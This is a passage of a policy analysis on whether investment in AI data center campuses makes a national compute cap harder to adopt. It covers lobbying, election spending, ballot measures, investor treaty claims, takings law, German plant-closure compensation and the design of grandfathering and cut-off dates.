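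1. Companies and investors commit more money to AI campuses each year.
2. A compute cap would cut the value of those commitments.
3. The people and institutions that would lose money see this coming and act against a cap.
4. Their action sways governments.
5. Their influence grows faster than the influence of people who want a cap.

If all five hold, governments that wait will find a cap harder to adopt.

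This chain is a reconstruction rather than one author's argument. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) makes the related but much broader argument that finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes more capable AI possible, and governance may respond "too slowly to shape trajectories before they become locked in". Herrera offers this as a framework for later research to test, not as a finding.

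Financial commitments have clearly grown. The five largest builders' leases that had not yet begun rose from $231 billion for 2024 to about $1.3 trillion in November 2026. A cap would also cost most parties money, although owners of finished campuses could gain if it stopped only new construction. The political part of the argument is much less certain. The comparison in the last premise matters most, because delay makes a cap harder to adopt only if opposition grows faster than support.

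### Why a few large losers can outweigh many small ones

In a 1965 book, the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups with a shared interest often fail to defend it. Each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so most leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily.

For a single investor, paying for a whole campaign against a cap makes sense if:

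share of the loss × total loss × fall in the chance of a cap > cost of the campaign

Suppose a cap would cost investors $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would make the cap 2 percentage points less likely. The campaign is worth $200 million to investors as a group. A company that would bear 40 percent of the loss gains $80 million from the campaign, so it would be willing to pay the full $50 million itself. A pension fund that would bear 1 percent gains only $2 million and would rather someone else paid.

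If the total loss doubles to $20 billion because twice as many pension funds each hold the same amount, no fund has more reason to act than before. If it doubles because the large company doubles its stake, that company has twice as much reason to act. The size of the largest stakes is therefore a better measure of political pressure than total commitments.

Selling bonds and ownership stakes in a campus spreads the risk among many institutions, but the guarantees behind these deals concentrate much of it in a few companies. Feeley (2026) reports in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that Meta put its maximum exposure to its data center ventures at $68.4 billion at the end of September. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion behind OpenAI's leases at one Ohio campus, payable if OpenAI defaults. Companies like these have the most reason to fight a cap, but they build or supply AI, so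 they would probably oppose one however the campuses were financed.

A fund manager has less reason to oppose a compute cap than its holdings suggest. PIMCO originally bought about $18 billion of Hyperion's bonds, and it invests mainly for clients. At an assumed fee of 0.5 percent, it would earn $90 million a year on them. A 10 percent fall in the bonds' value would cost the clients $1.8 billion and reduce PIMCO's fees by $9 million a year. The clients would lose far more, but each probably holds only a small part of the total.

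### Politics as a contest between owners

Olson's theory explains who organizes at a given moment. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), by the political scientists Colgan, Green and Hale, offers an explanation of how the balance changes over time. It divides owners into those whose assets cause climate change, such as oil fields, and those whose assets are threatened by it, such as coastal property. Each group wants policies that protect its own assets at the other's expense.

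The theory assumes that owners with more valuable assets have more power. They can spend more on lobbying, and politicians are reluctant to harm an important industry even without being lobbied. A policy that lowers the value of one group's assets therefore weakens that group in later political disputes.

If the same is true of AI, delaying a cap would strengthen its opponents. Each year of building adds to the assets a cap would devalue, and opponents of a later cap would also have more money to fight it.

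It is harder to say who would support a cap than who would oppose it. Colgan and colleagues count labor as an asset, so extending their theory to AI would put workers whose jobs are at risk on the side a cap protects. But no large industry profits from less computing the way solar companies profit from the decline of coal. Even in climate politics, where such companies exist, Green argues in *Existential Politics* (2025), a book on the same theory, that fossil fuel owners outnumber the owners of green assets and have more political influence. Green proposes enlarging the second group through international rules on tax, finance and trade.

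The history of climate politics also suggests that an industry can be quiet about a policy and still fight it later. According to Colgan and colleagues, fossil fuel owners put little effort into opposing environmentalists until the mid-1990s because they were important enough to the economy to feel safe. They mobilized once climate policy became a real threat. Some investors in AI campuses may be quiet in 2026 only because no national compute cap is close to becoming law.

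Asset values don't fully explain attitudes toward climate policy. Norway is rich in oil but relatively favorable to climate policy. The paper attributes this partly to Norwegian culture and partly to the country's conversion of oil money into a more flexible sovereign wealth fund.

### Who finally bears a loss: evidence from oil and gas

Whether investors act depends partly on how much each would lose. *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (Semieniuk, Holden and eight colleagues, 2022) estimates this for oil and gas.

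The researchers compared two forecasts. In the first, investors expect governments to continue with existing policies, and the world warms by about 3.5°C. In the second, the European Union and East Asia keep their promises to cut net emissions to zero, the world warms by about 2°C, and demand for oil and gas falls. The researchers calculated how much less profit each of 43,439 production sites would earn over 15 years under the second forecast. The lost profits came to $1.4 trillion, discounted at 6 percent a year.

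They then followed the losses through a network of 1.8 million companies. The table shows how much of the total fell at each stage on members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Stage | Where the loss falls | OECD share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country with the oil or gas field | 39.2% |
| 2 | The country where the oil company has its headquarters | 51.7% |
| 3 | The companies and funds that ultimately own the oil company | 57.1% |
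| 4 | The governments and people who own those companies and funds | 55.5% |

Governments bore $484 billion of the final loss, or 34 percent, and private individuals bore more than half. Pension funds lost $90 billion on assets they owned directly, and pension savers lost more through asset managers.

The richest 10 percent of American households bore about 82 percent of the US losses, but this came to only 0.4 percent of their net worth. A household worth $3 million would lose about $12,000, and few people would start a political campaign over that amount.

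Semieniuk and Holden nevertheless expect some wealthy owners to use their influence to seek compensation. That is a prediction, since the study measured ownership and not lobbying. The study supports the idea that losses reach people far from the physical site, but it can't show that those people do anything about them.

Workers and suppliers may have a stronger motive than shareholders to oppose a cap. The study found that the lost revenue that would have gone to wages and suppliers was, on average, four times the lost profit. Someone whose job depends on an industry can lose most of their income, while a diversified shareholder loses a fraction of a percent. Construction unions are already among the most visible defenders of AI data centers.

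The comparison with AI campuses is imperfect because the oil and gas study traced shares, while campus owners rely heavily on debt. Tracing AI losses the same way would also require ownership records that many private lenders don't publish.

### What developers and financiers have done

Several organized groups now campaign on AI or data centers in the United States, and they don't all want the same thing.

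| Group | Main known backers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |
| American Infrastructure Alliance | Blackstone, QTS, SoftBank, OpenAI and construction unions | Standards for data centers instead of moratoriums |
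| Data Center Coalition | Data center companies | Members pay for their own power and shouldn't be singled out |

The last position comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026).

Lobbying has increased along with construction. More than 200 companies and groups lobbied the federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, compared with fewer than 100 a year earlier (Cama 2026, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*). They lobbied on electricity rates, grid connections and a proposed national moratorium. The total doesn't show how many opposed limits on building, and some were mainly trying to protect electricity customers.

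Utilities were among the most active. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on federal lobbying that quarter and Southern Company spent $3.2 million, although those totals cover every issue. A lobbyist for electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities told Cama that utilities wanted "an orderly structure" that would protect customers and still let them serve data centers. A utility that earns its profit by building has an obvious reason to want to serve data centers. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that this profit model is making it harder to weed out speculative projects.

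AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't give the money to candidates. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future.

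The $79 million includes spending by both sides of the regulation debate. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Anthropic needs enormous amounts of computing power and would be exposed to many kinds of cap, yet it has backed the network that favors stronger rules. Its support shows that a large financial stake doesn't always produce opposition to regulation, although supporting safeguards isn't the same as supporting a compute cap.

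The amount is also tiny for an industry of this size, about one month's interest on Meta's El Paso bonds. AI companies and their investors could spend many times more to oppose a cap that seriously threatened them.

There is little evidence that the financiers of AI campuses have lobbied against limits on computing. The clearest example is Blackstone's support for the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026), in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*, reports that the alliance is planning campaigns in seven states and hopes to prevent moratoriums in 2027. Blackstone owns QTS, which also backs the alliance, so it is acting at least partly as a developer. SoftBank also has a direct interest in building. Andreessen and Horowitz are financiers in a broader sense, but their firm is known for buying shares in technology companies rather than lending to campuses.

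Nichols names no bond manager, insurer or bank among the backers. This is only weak evidence that lenders are indifferent, because they can work through trade associations or speak to officials privately. In the autumn of 2026, lenders' public comments were mostly about credit, with complaints about tenants' rights to leave, remote sites and the amount of debt on sale.

Lenders can also protect themselves without entering politics, by charging more, making shorter loans or selling what they hold. Colgan and colleagues point out that selling an asset doesn't remove the political interest, because the buyer now wants to protect it. But a buyer who paid less than the original lender has less to lose. According to Feeley, the debt behind Oracle's New Mexico campus has traded near 80 cents on the dollar. Someone who buys at 80 cents and later recovers 75 loses 5 cents, while the original lender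 would have lost 25 if it had kept the debt.

### Whether governments have listened

The AI industry's political spending had poor results in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, according to Stan's figures, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In New York, the network helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

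The networks seem to have seen the risk before election day. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Much of their other general election money went to safe seats.

Win rates are almost meaningless when a super PAC mostly backs favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network reported winning about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side crypto and AI groups supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive general election races called by the next morning. Most of the groups'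 money came from crypto, and Democrats did well across the country, so many of those candidates might have lost anyway. The results show that money couldn't overcome the voters' mood in 2026, but they don't measure how much it helped.

Lobbying may have had more effect in Washington. Cama writes that it hadn't stopped Congress and the administration from acting on data centers but was at least "keeping national moratorium demands at bay". It's hard to know how much credit the lobbyists deserve, since neither party's leaders had ever endorsed a moratorium and President Trump was publicly praising the industry.

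Politicians may be protecting the industry because so much economic growth depends on it, which would fit the theory's claim that important assets have power even without lobbying. Opponents of moratoriums make this argument openly. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Stop foreign interests from stealing America's AI future* (2026), Bartlett Cleland cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI capital spending added 1.1 percent to US growth in the first half of 2025. Cleland also accuses foreign donors of spending more than $39 million to block American data centers, a figure from the American Energy Institute.

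The evidence from state governments is mixed. In Maine, Governor Mills vetoed a moratorium because it didn't exempt one $550 million project. The veto is consistent with the delay argument, and very little money was at stake. In Louisiana, an Entergy executive suggested changes to motions before the commission that regulates the company.

But other governors turned against the industry even after companies had promised to spend billions of dollars in their states. Greg Abbott of Texas had strongly supported data centers until he halted approvals for new ones in August 2026. He later said the companies had "dug their own grave". Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and tightened the rules for data centers a year later.

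The difference may be how closely voters were watching. A utility can influence the wording of a motion that few people will read, but companies have a much harder time winning an argument about household electricity bills during an election. A national compute cap would attract a lot of attention when Congress voted on it. But the definitions that determine its cost, such as what counts as training or as an upgrade, would probably come later in technical rules, where companies that stand to lose money would have more influence.

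### Whether opposition to building is growing faster

Voters and electricity customers organized quickly in 2026. In April, at least eleven states besides Maine were considering data center moratoriums, according to NYU Stern's *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to impose one. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost all but one. The five largest builders' leases that had not yet begun nearly doubled between March and November.

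Ohio, where Nvidia is guaranteeing much of OpenAI's rent, had 21 of the 41 measures. Four Ohio communities banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction. The state already has more than 200 data centers, so a large existing industry didn't make its voters friendlier to more building.

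In Texas, Gina Hinojosa, who had urged Abbott to impose a moratorium, won the governorship, and James Talarico won a Senate seat. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Talarico wants to end a state tax break for data centers whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for them.

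New construction seems to create opposition, because a new campus gives neighbors something specific to object to, and a new power plant does the same for the utility's customers. If so, opposition will tend to grow along with commitments, and a larger industry won't necessarily be politically stronger. The evidence from 2026 points against the claim that supporters of a halt on new construction are falling behind.

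The political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose work Colgan and colleagues build on, classified regulations by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stopping a local campus has large benefits for the people nearby, so they have a reason to organize. That incentive doesn't carry over to every kind of cap. A limit on training runs would spread its benefits across everyone dangerous AI might harm, while a few companies paid most of the cost. Wilson's framework predicts that such a law needs committed activists or politicians to push it through.

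Most of the objections Trapnell lists concern water, electricity, land and noise. A training limit would do little about any of them, because the same buildings could still run finished models. Some opponents also fear for their jobs or for humanity's survival, and they might support limits on AI itself. The ballot results don't show how many voters share these fears.

The industry is trying to remove local objections without accepting a limit. Seven technology companies, including Meta, Google and OpenAI, promised at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. CRE Daily's *Data Center Capital Markets Leaders Pledge to Fund Power* points out that the pledge is voluntary and has no means of enforcement. In the American Infrastructure Alliance's own poll, 67 percent of Ohioans surveyed viewed data centers unfavorably and 18 percent favorably. The numbers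 reversed when the poll described data centers that came with promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue.

A poll by a group with a stake in the result deserves some skepticism, and people may not believe a real company that promises to keep bills down. But if companies did keep bills down, much of the opposition could fade while the investments remained. A cap might then be harder to pass than in 2026.

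Opposition could also weaken once campuses are finished, because electricity customers may need the tenant to keep paying for power plants built for it. New York may have made a similar distinction between new and existing sites. While its halt on new construction was in effect, the state set aside a bill that could affect existing sites. *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) describes the bill, which would require large data centers to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

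### Investors who own a little of everything

A large pension fund might lose money from a cap and still have a financial reason to support it. The fund owns shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt it far more than losses on a few campuses.

Some investors have made this argument about climate change. In 2017, institutions with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 countries to keep supporting the Paris climate agreement, saying that limiting climate change was essential to protecting their investments. Many of them presumably also owned shares in oil companies.

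Whether a compute cap would be worth its cost to an investment fund depends on how much the fund would lose and how much danger the cap would remove. Suppose a fund has $100 billion, including $1 billion in campus debt. If a cap cut the value of that debt by 20 percent, the fund would lose $200 million. If an AI catastrophe would destroy half the fund, or $50 billion, the cap would make up for that loss by making the catastrophe 0.4 percentage points less likely.

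The result changes a good deal if the fund also has $15 billion in technology companies whose shares would fall 20 percent under the cap. Its total loss would then be $3.2 billion, and the cap would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 6.4 percentage points for the fund to break even. On these numbers, a fund manager who thought AI was fairly safe would oppose the cap. Most savers are probably in a similar position, with much more money in technology shares than in the bonds of any campus. Losses on those shares are therefore more likely to turn them against a cap than losses on campus vehicles.

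Olson's problem also applies to investors who would benefit from a cap. Each fund would be protected even if it did nothing, while its manager might have to explain an immediate loss to clients. The signers of the 2017 letter gave up very little, and they asked governments to keep an existing agreement. Asking governments to adopt a new limit that would lower share prices right away is a much bigger step.

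### A credit bust or a public rescue

The delay argument depends on commitments continuing to grow, but a credit bust could shrink them before any government acted. If a campus worth $14 billion lost half its value in a bust, a cap that removed 30 percent of the remaining value would cost investors $2.1 billion instead of $4.2 billion. A halt on new sites would cost them even less, because few lenders would be financing new sites after a bust.

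Owners with smaller stakes may still fight a cap hard. Colgan and colleagues expect politics to be fiercest when owners could completely lose something of central importance to them. A developer that has barely survived a bust might resist a modest cap harder than a rich company would resist a severe one, because even a small loss could put it out of business. It would have less money to spend on politics, but it could point to the workers and lenders who would be hurt if it failed.

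The government might also cover losses. Feeley predicts that lenders will be left with idle data centers when a large tenant leaves, and that Washington will support them because it considers computing power strategically important. Data center debt would then resemble American mortgage debt after 2008, with private investors keeping the gains and the public covering the losses. This is one newsletter writer's forecast, and Feeley acknowledges that none of the warning signs so far was a default. A rescue would also be hard to justify to voters who had just rejected data centers almost everywhere they were on the ballot.

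Governments could probably afford to cover investors' losses. In the oil and gas study, covering every loss would have cost most rich countries no more than 1 to 2 percent of a year's GDP. Semieniuk and Holden were more worried that investors who expect a rescue have less reason to stop lending to projects that may fail. An expected rescue could therefore keep commitments growing for longer and make lenders less worried about a cap.

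Once the government had guaranteed the debt, a cap that emptied the campuses would cost taxpayers money, and the officials responsible for limiting AI would also be responsible for that loss. But those officials would have unusual bargaining power while negotiating a rescue. Owners facing bankruptcy might accept limits on training, or the closure of some sites, in return for public money. The government would have much less to offer them after it had paid.

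## Legal claims, compensation and exemptions for existing sites

Investors who fail to stop a compute cap can still sue the government for their losses. To win, an investor has to hold something the law protects as property, and the government has to have done something to it that requires compensation. A fall in the investment's value isn't enough on its own. Foreign investors may be protected by a treaty, while American owners have to rely mainly on the Constitution.

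### Claims by foreign investors

An investment treaty lets an investor from one country bring a claim against another country's government before arbitrators, usually without going through that country's courts. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* explains how the roughly 2,600 agreements in force might apply to AI campuses. The law firm is looking for clients among these investors and labels the note as advertising, so it has a reason to make claims sound promising.

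Many treaties define an investment broadly, so shares in a campus, loans, bonds, equipment financing, leases, permits, grid connections and tax agreements can all qualify. Each claimant has to qualify separately, so a treaty that protects a borrower may not protect its lender. Some treaties also exclude certain kinds of debt.

Investors usually rely on two protections. "Fair and equitable treatment" generally requires a government to act openly, without arbitrariness or coercion, and to respect expectations created by its own specific commitments. The rule against indirect expropriation applies when a government leaves an investor as the legal owner but destroys the investment's economic value. In 2017, arbitrators found that Peru had done this to the mining company Bear Creek when, after local protests, it revoked the decree on which the company's silver project depended.

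A campus owner with a signed tax agreement would have a stronger claim than one that had simply expected the law to stay the same, judging by the claims brought against Spain over renewable energy. In 2007 Spain guaranteed renewable energy producers a fixed price for their electricity, and between 2010 and 2014 it dismantled the scheme. Investors brought more than fifty claims, worth over $10 billion in total, and won most of those decided so far. According to Quinn Emanuel, Spain did better against investors who had relied only on a general law than against those who could point to an individual commitment, such as a decree about a named plant.

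Arbitrators usually award money rather than order a government to repeal a law, so a country that lost could keep its cap and pay the investor. In a study by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, governments paid or settled about 90 percent of the damages awards with a known outcome. Spain is a notable exception, with at least $1.3 billion unpaid.

Governments can argue that a cap applies to everyone, serves a real public purpose and is proportionate to the danger, and arbitrators may accept this defense. Many newer treaties also have national security exceptions, some of which let the government itself judge whether its security is at stake. A cap aimed at dangerous AI would fit such an exception better than most economic rules, unless the government applied it only to foreign companies.

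A government that halts projects can weaken its defense against compensation claims by neglecting the problem it cited as the reason. Ontario halted offshore wind projects because of scientific uncertainty, although Windstream already had a contract to sell power there. Arbitrators found that the government had done little to resolve the uncertainty and had left Windstream's position unresolved. They awarded the company 25.2 million Canadian dollars. Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium, which has no end date, could invite a similar claim if Congress passed it and then stopped working on the laws that would end it.

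The United States has no investment treaty with the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait or Qatar, so some of the largest foreign investors in American campuses, including MGX and the Kuwait Investment Authority, couldn't bring a treaty claim directly. Singapore's trade agreement with the United States allows investor claims, which might help Temasek.

An investor can sometimes gain protection by holding its stake through a company in a country that has an investment treaty with the host country. It must do this before a dispute becomes foreseeable, as K&L Gates warns foreign owners of data centers in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Two moratorium bills are already before Congress, so the US government could argue that it is too late to restructure.

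Governments that agreed on an international cap could also limit these claims by stating in the treaty that investors from member countries can't seek compensation for the cap under older agreements. Investors from other countries would keep whatever rights they had.

### When an American owner could demand payment

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". An owner can argue that a law is a regulatory taking, meaning that it restricts property so severely that the government should pay as if it had seized the property. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (2023) explains that owners usually bring such claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally can't block a law, so these claims too would make a federal cap expensive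 without stopping it.

The strictest compensation rule comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). The U.S. Supreme Court held that a government must pay when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited that use. David Lucas had bought two beach lots in South Carolina for $975,000 in 1986, and two years later the state banned permanent homes there. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless and awarded him $1.23 million. As an example of the exception, the Supreme Court said a government could order the removal of a nuclear plant, without compensation, if the plant was found to sit on an earthquake fault.

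A government might compare a dangerous AI campus to that plant, but it would have to show that older legal principles already prohibited the activity. A new declaration by Congress that AI is dangerous wouldn't be enough. The Court also said that allowing similar owners to continue is evidence against such a prohibition, so a law that closed some campuses and exempted others would weaken this defense.

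The *Lucas* rule covers land, but most of the money in an AI campus goes into chips and other equipment. In the same opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that owners of personal property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. That remark was mainly about goods whose only use is to be sold, so it may not apply to chips, which earn money by running. Even so, chip owners probably couldn't rely on *Lucas* for automatic compensation.

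Most other restrictions fall under a more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The city had refused to let Penn Central build a 53-story office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court considered how much the company had lost, whether the restriction upset the expectations behind its investment, and what kind of action the government had taken. It ruled against Penn Central, which could still earn a reasonable return from the station and was allowed to transfer its unused building rights to other sites.

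Suppose a developer has permits for two gigawatts on one site and has built one when a new law limits sites to one gigawatt. The developer would probably lose a claim for compensation, because courts compare an owner's loss with the value left in the whole property. It would have a stronger claim if it had already spent heavily on the second gigawatt. A law that let companies trade their allowances would weaken the claim, as transferable building rights did in New York.

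A permanent order to switch off every server would give the owner a much stronger case. Even then, the *Lucas* rule might not apply, because the land and buildings could be put to other uses. The owner could show a very large loss under the *Penn Central* test, but the closest precedent favors the government.

That precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered nonessential gold mines to close, hoping their workers would move to copper and other mines needed for the war. It exempted small mines and kept the order in force until June 1945. The Court held that the mine owners were owed no compensation and pointed out that the government had never occupied the mines or taken their equipment. But the order was a temporary wartime measure, and a court might treat a permanent peacetime shutdown differently.

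The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence would consolidate AI chips in monitored facilities. If the US government took possession of privately owned chips to do this, it would probably owe their market value, which could be close to $30 billion for a new one-gigawatt campus. It generally wouldn't owe the profits the owner had hoped to make from AI. Leaving the chips where they are, under seal or inspection, would carry less legal risk.

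If the government seized a whole campus, the tenant would have a claim too. The Supreme Court has taken the likely renewal of a lease into account when valuing a tenant's buildings, so Meta would want to show that it had expected to stay at Hyperion for 20 years. However, Meta leaves renewals out of its reported commitments because they aren't "reasonably certain".

A temporary halt is the easiest limit to defend. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that a 32-month ban on development around Lake Tahoe didn't require compensation, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002). Courts judge each halt under the *Penn Central* test, so another of the same length could still require compensation. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises local governments to keep a halt short,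 exempt existing applications and allow exceptions for hardship.

A lawsuit can lead a small government to back down before a court rules. In 2026 the developer RCM Hill sued Hill County, Texas, for $100 million over a one-year moratorium. The county repealed the moratorium within weeks, and RCM Hill dropped the case in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. The county was vulnerable mainly because Texas counties generally have no zoning power, so the case is weak evidence about takings claims. A federal cap wouldn't have that weakness, and the Treasury could bear a much larger claim.

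### What Germany paid to close power plants

Germany has agreed to compensate two groups of energy companies for closures it ordered. Its 2020 coal law set a final closing date of 2038 and promised payments to the two main companies burning lignite, a soft and heavily polluting coal. In 2021 it also settled ten years of litigation over its decision to close nuclear plants early.

| Plants | Company | Payment |
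|---|---|---|
| Lignite | RWE | €2.6B |
| Lignite | LEAG | Up to €1.75B |
| Nuclear | Vattenfall | €1.425B |
| Nuclear | RWE | €880M |
| Nuclear | EnBW | €80M |
| Nuclear | E.ON | €42.5M |
| Total | | About €6.8B |

The total is roughly $8 billion, a little over half the cost of a one-gigawatt AI campus without its chips. Most of the German plants were decades old, so their owners had already recovered much of the original cost, whereas the owners of a new AI campus would have had almost no time to do so. Many of the lignite plants were also becoming less profitable as carbon prices rose.

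Under the terms, the lignite companies agreed not to sue over the closures. €550 million of LEAG's payment depends on whether its plants would have stayed profitable long enough to lose money from the early closure. A compute cap could use a similar formula so that taxpayers don't compensate investors for campuses that would have failed anyway.

Germany instead asked owners of hard coal plants to bid the payment they would accept to close, and lowered the maximum price in later rounds. In the first auction, owners agreed to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million, about €66 million per gigawatt. One winning bid was for Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which was only about five years old. The price was low because owners expected to earn so little by staying open. Buying out AI campuses would likewise be much cheaper after a credit bust than during a boom.

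Germany broke a promise to its nuclear operators when it extended the permitted lives of their reactors in late 2010 and then reversed the decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion under an investment treaty, according to Quinn Emanuel. It settled for a third of that. The same share of the full cost of a $44 billion campus would be about $14.6 billion, but the percentage is only a rough guide because companies tend to start with high claims.

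The nuclear companies had also gone to Germany's Constitutional Court. It upheld most of the closure law in 2016, but ruled that the companies should be compensated for certain electricity they could no longer produce and for investments they had made relying on the 2010 extension. Only investments made before mid-March 2011 qualified, because after that the companies knew the policy might change.

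Neither case shows that compensation has to delay a limit. Vattenfall's two reactors stayed shut throughout the ten-year dispute. Coal plants closed more slowly, but the government chose that timetable partly to protect workers and the power supply. The cases suggest that a government pays more when it encourages an investment and then quickly reverses its policy. Each new tax agreement or permit for an AI campus could therefore make a later cap more expensive.

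### Deciding which sites to exempt

Grandfathering, or exempting existing sites from a new limit, removes the strongest legal claims, which are those over finished campuses. It also benefits the owners of those campuses if the limit makes compute scarce. But the law has to define an existing site, and the definition can change the amount of exempt capacity by several gigawatts.

The table applies four definitions to Hyperion, assuming that the cut-off date is in mid-2027 and that none of the leased buildings has opened by then.

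| What the law exempts | Exempt capacity at Hyperion | What other developers would do before the date |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with announced plans | 5 gigawatts | Announce larger plans |
| Projects with financing in place | About 2 gigawatts | Sign contracts |
| Buildings already operating | None | Finish and connect buildings |
| Chips already running | None | Install more chips |

Defining "existing site" generously prevents lawsuits but also exempts campuses that don't exist yet. A strict definition exempts little, but the owners of half-built campuses then face large losses and have good reasons to sue.

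Owners of unfinished campuses could also argue that an exemption letting their competitors keep computing is unfair. Justice Anthony Kennedy made a similar objection in a separate opinion in *Lucas*, writing that South Carolina had acted only after most of the neighboring lots had houses, "throwing the whole burden" onto the few that remained. A hardship fund for half-built sites would weaken this objection and probably cost far less than exempting every planned gigawatt.

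State law protects some unfinished projects through vested rights, which let a developer finish under the old rules. The law firm Vorys says a developer in some states can gain certain rights by submitting a complete permit application. In North Carolina, ECO TIP West is suing over a county moratorium that blocks its planned 750-megawatt data center. The company says it had a zoning permit and had spent more than $11 million. The buildings and their systems would cost about $10.5 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, so the company is trying to protect the whole project after spending about 0.1 percent of that amount.

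Congress could override these state rights, but the federal government might then face takings claims. If Congress copied the more generous state rules, a developer could get an exemption for a very large campus by filing some paperwork and spending a few million dollars.

### The rush before a cut-off date

Announcing a cut-off date early gives investors time to adjust and makes it harder for them to claim that the law surprised them. It also gives them a reason to build as much as possible before the date.

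American wind power shows how strongly a deadline can affect when developers build. Developers expected a federal tax credit to end for projects that weren't running by the end of 2012. They installed about 13 gigawatts that year and only about 1 gigawatt in 2013. When Congress renewed the credit, it required developers only to have started construction by the new deadline. The tax authorities counted spending 5 percent of a project's cost as a start, so a developer could qualify by buying some equipment and putting it in storage.

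New restrictions can cause a rush like the one for the wind subsidy. American companies bought about 284,000 heavy trucks in 2006, before stricter exhaust standards made new ones more expensive, and about 151,000 in 2007, though a weaker freight market explains part of the fall. Companies would have bought many of the early trucks a year or two later anyway. Under a permanent cap, a campus finished just before the deadline might otherwise never have been built, so the rush would do more lasting damage to the policy.

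AI companies couldn't speed up as easily as truck buyers. They were already building quickly in 2026, and many projects were waiting for power or financing. Lenders would also be nervous about a campus that could become unusable if it missed the deadline by a month. The richest companies, which can pay for construction themselves, would have the best chance of finishing in time. Smaller developers would be more likely to rush to file applications and sign contracts.

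The law firm WilmerHale recommends that developers obtain key permits and document their spending in case a government later imposes a moratorium. This suggests that developers are already rushing to assemble such paperwork. The advice is sensible for any one developer, but if they all follow it, a law that exempts permitted projects will exempt many more of them.

A government can avoid most of the rush to build by making the cut-off date the day it announces the policy. Anyone who starts building after that day does so at their own risk, even if the legislature takes another year to pass the law. Germany's nuclear compensation worked similarly, excluding investments made after mid-March 2011. But a backdated law looks retroactive, which can strengthen a treaty claim. Developers might also ignore the date if they thought the bill would fail, as most bills do.

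New York instead paused new projects and left the permanent rules for later. Its legislature passed a moratorium on June 4, 2026, and less than six weeks later Governor Hochul replaced it with her own order, which covers data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts. Developers had too little time in between to build anything large. McGuireWoods (2026) describes a similar approach in Texas, where Governor Abbott paused new grid connections for data centers until state agencies finish an audit.

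Pausing first has a legal advantage too. In the Lake Tahoe case, the Supreme Court worried that if governments had to compensate owners for every moratorium, they would stop using them, and owners would rush to build before new rules arrived. That reasoning would support a federal pause with a fixed limit of a year or two, but Sanders's open-ended version would be harder to defend.

Generous compensation could restart the rush to build. If builders expected full payment for anything under way by the cut-off date, they would have little reason to slow down, because taxpayers would cover the loss. A government that plans to compensate builders could announce from the start that it will reimburse only part of what they spent before a date that has already passed.

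### Cap clauses in new contracts

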